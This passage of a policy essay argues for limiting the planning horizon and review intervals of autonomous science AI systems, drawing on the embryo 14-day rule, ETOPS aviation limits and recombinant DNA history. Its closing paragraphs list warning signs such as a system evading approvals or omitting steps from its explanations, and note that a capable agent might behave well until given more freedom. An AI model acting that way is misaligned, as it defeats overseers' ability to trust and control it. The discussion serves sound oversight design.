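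### Compliance before a limit binds

A limit binds when someone would do something different without it. The three histories look alike from that moment on:

| Limit | Began to bind | First major relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days for embryos | 2016 | 2021 in the ISSCR guidelines; none yet in British or Dutch law |
| 60 minutes for twins | Early 1980s, for ocean flights | 1985 |
| Recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | 1975 for the pause; 1978 for the NIH guidelines |

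Apart from the embryo laws, none of these limits lasted much more than five years unchanged once it blocked something people badly wanted to do. Because these limits were all relaxed, they can't show how often limits survive. Still, the embryo limit's long history of perfect compliance would have badly misled anyone who used it in 2015 to predict how scientists would regard the limit by 2021.

Suppose an observer thinks a limit is equally likely to be robust or fragile. Once it binds, a robust limit has a 95% chance of getting through each year without a violation and a fragile one has an 80% chance. Before it binds, both are certain to get through. Twenty-five such years leave the odds exactly where they were, at 1 to 1. Ten years in which it binds, with no violation, raise them to

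$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.80}\right)^{10} \approx 5.6$$

to 1 in favour of robust.

Most caps on lookahead would now be at an early stage, before longer planning gives laboratories a competitive advantage. Years of compliance would therefore not show what laboratories will do once that advantage appears. Better evidence would come from problems where lookahead already helps, or from review intervals, which constrain a fast robot immediately.

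The years before a limit restricts anyone can still be useful. Parliament passed the embryo limit before it affected scientists' work, and by 2016 Britain had a regulator, a criminal law and a generation of embryologists trained under the rule. The American team followed the limit although no law required it. Agreeing on a horizon limit early might build similar habits, but they would have to withstand more rivalry than the two cooperating embryo teams faced.

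### Raising a limit in stages

A limit can be useful even if it is later relaxed. Regulators have raised the ETOPS limit for twin-engine airliners several times, and no airliner on an extended flight appears to have crashed because both engines failed for unrelated reasons. A regulator could first limit autonomous science systems to planning one experiment ahead or running for a day between reviews, then allow more as evidence accumulates. Osogami's proposal would raise the permitted number of actions in much the same way.

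Such a procedure also changes where competitors direct their effort. Boeing could gain an advantage by proving that the 777 was reliable, so it spent money on tests. A laboratory under a permanent cap can gain an advantage only by evading the cap or lobbying for its repeal. A laboratory that expects a fair chance at a longer planning horizon next year has more reason to comply with this year's limit.

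Aviation regulators have also tightened limits that they had relaxed in stages. In 2018 the FAA cut the permitted diversion time for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140 after cracks appeared in the compressor blades of their Rolls-Royce engines. If one engine stopped, the other would have to work harder for hours, which could make it fail too. The FAA acted before the problem had caused the loss of an aircraft. A regulator of science systems would need the same power, and would have to use it on laboratories that had already planned their work around the longer horizon.

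The harder problem is finding a measure for autonomous science systems that works like the engine shutdown rate. Engine shutdowns are frequent enough to count and usually hurt no one. Fifty twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 250,000 engine-hours in 250 days, and at the 180-minute standard they would have about five shutdowns in that time. But if a system might cause a serious disaster once in a million years of operation, confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million years of operation without a disaster, or 300 years with 10,000 laboratories.

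Regulators would therefore have to count warning signs instead, such as how often a system departs from its submitted plan, tries to get around an approval, or leaves a relevant step out of its explanation. Nobody knows how closely these figures would track the danger of losing control. As Osogami warned, a capable agent might also behave well until it is given more freedom, so staged relaxation works much better for narrow optimisers and accidental faults than for capable general-purpose agents.

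Laboratories could copy the way ETOPS divides the burden of proof. The manufacturer shows that the aircraft and its engines are reliable enough, using data from every airline that flies them, and each airline then shows that it can maintain and operate them. A developer could likewise pool the records of every laboratory that uses its planning software. A small laboratory would then only have to show that its own people can review the plans, rather than spend years collecting safety data that a larger rival could gather in months.
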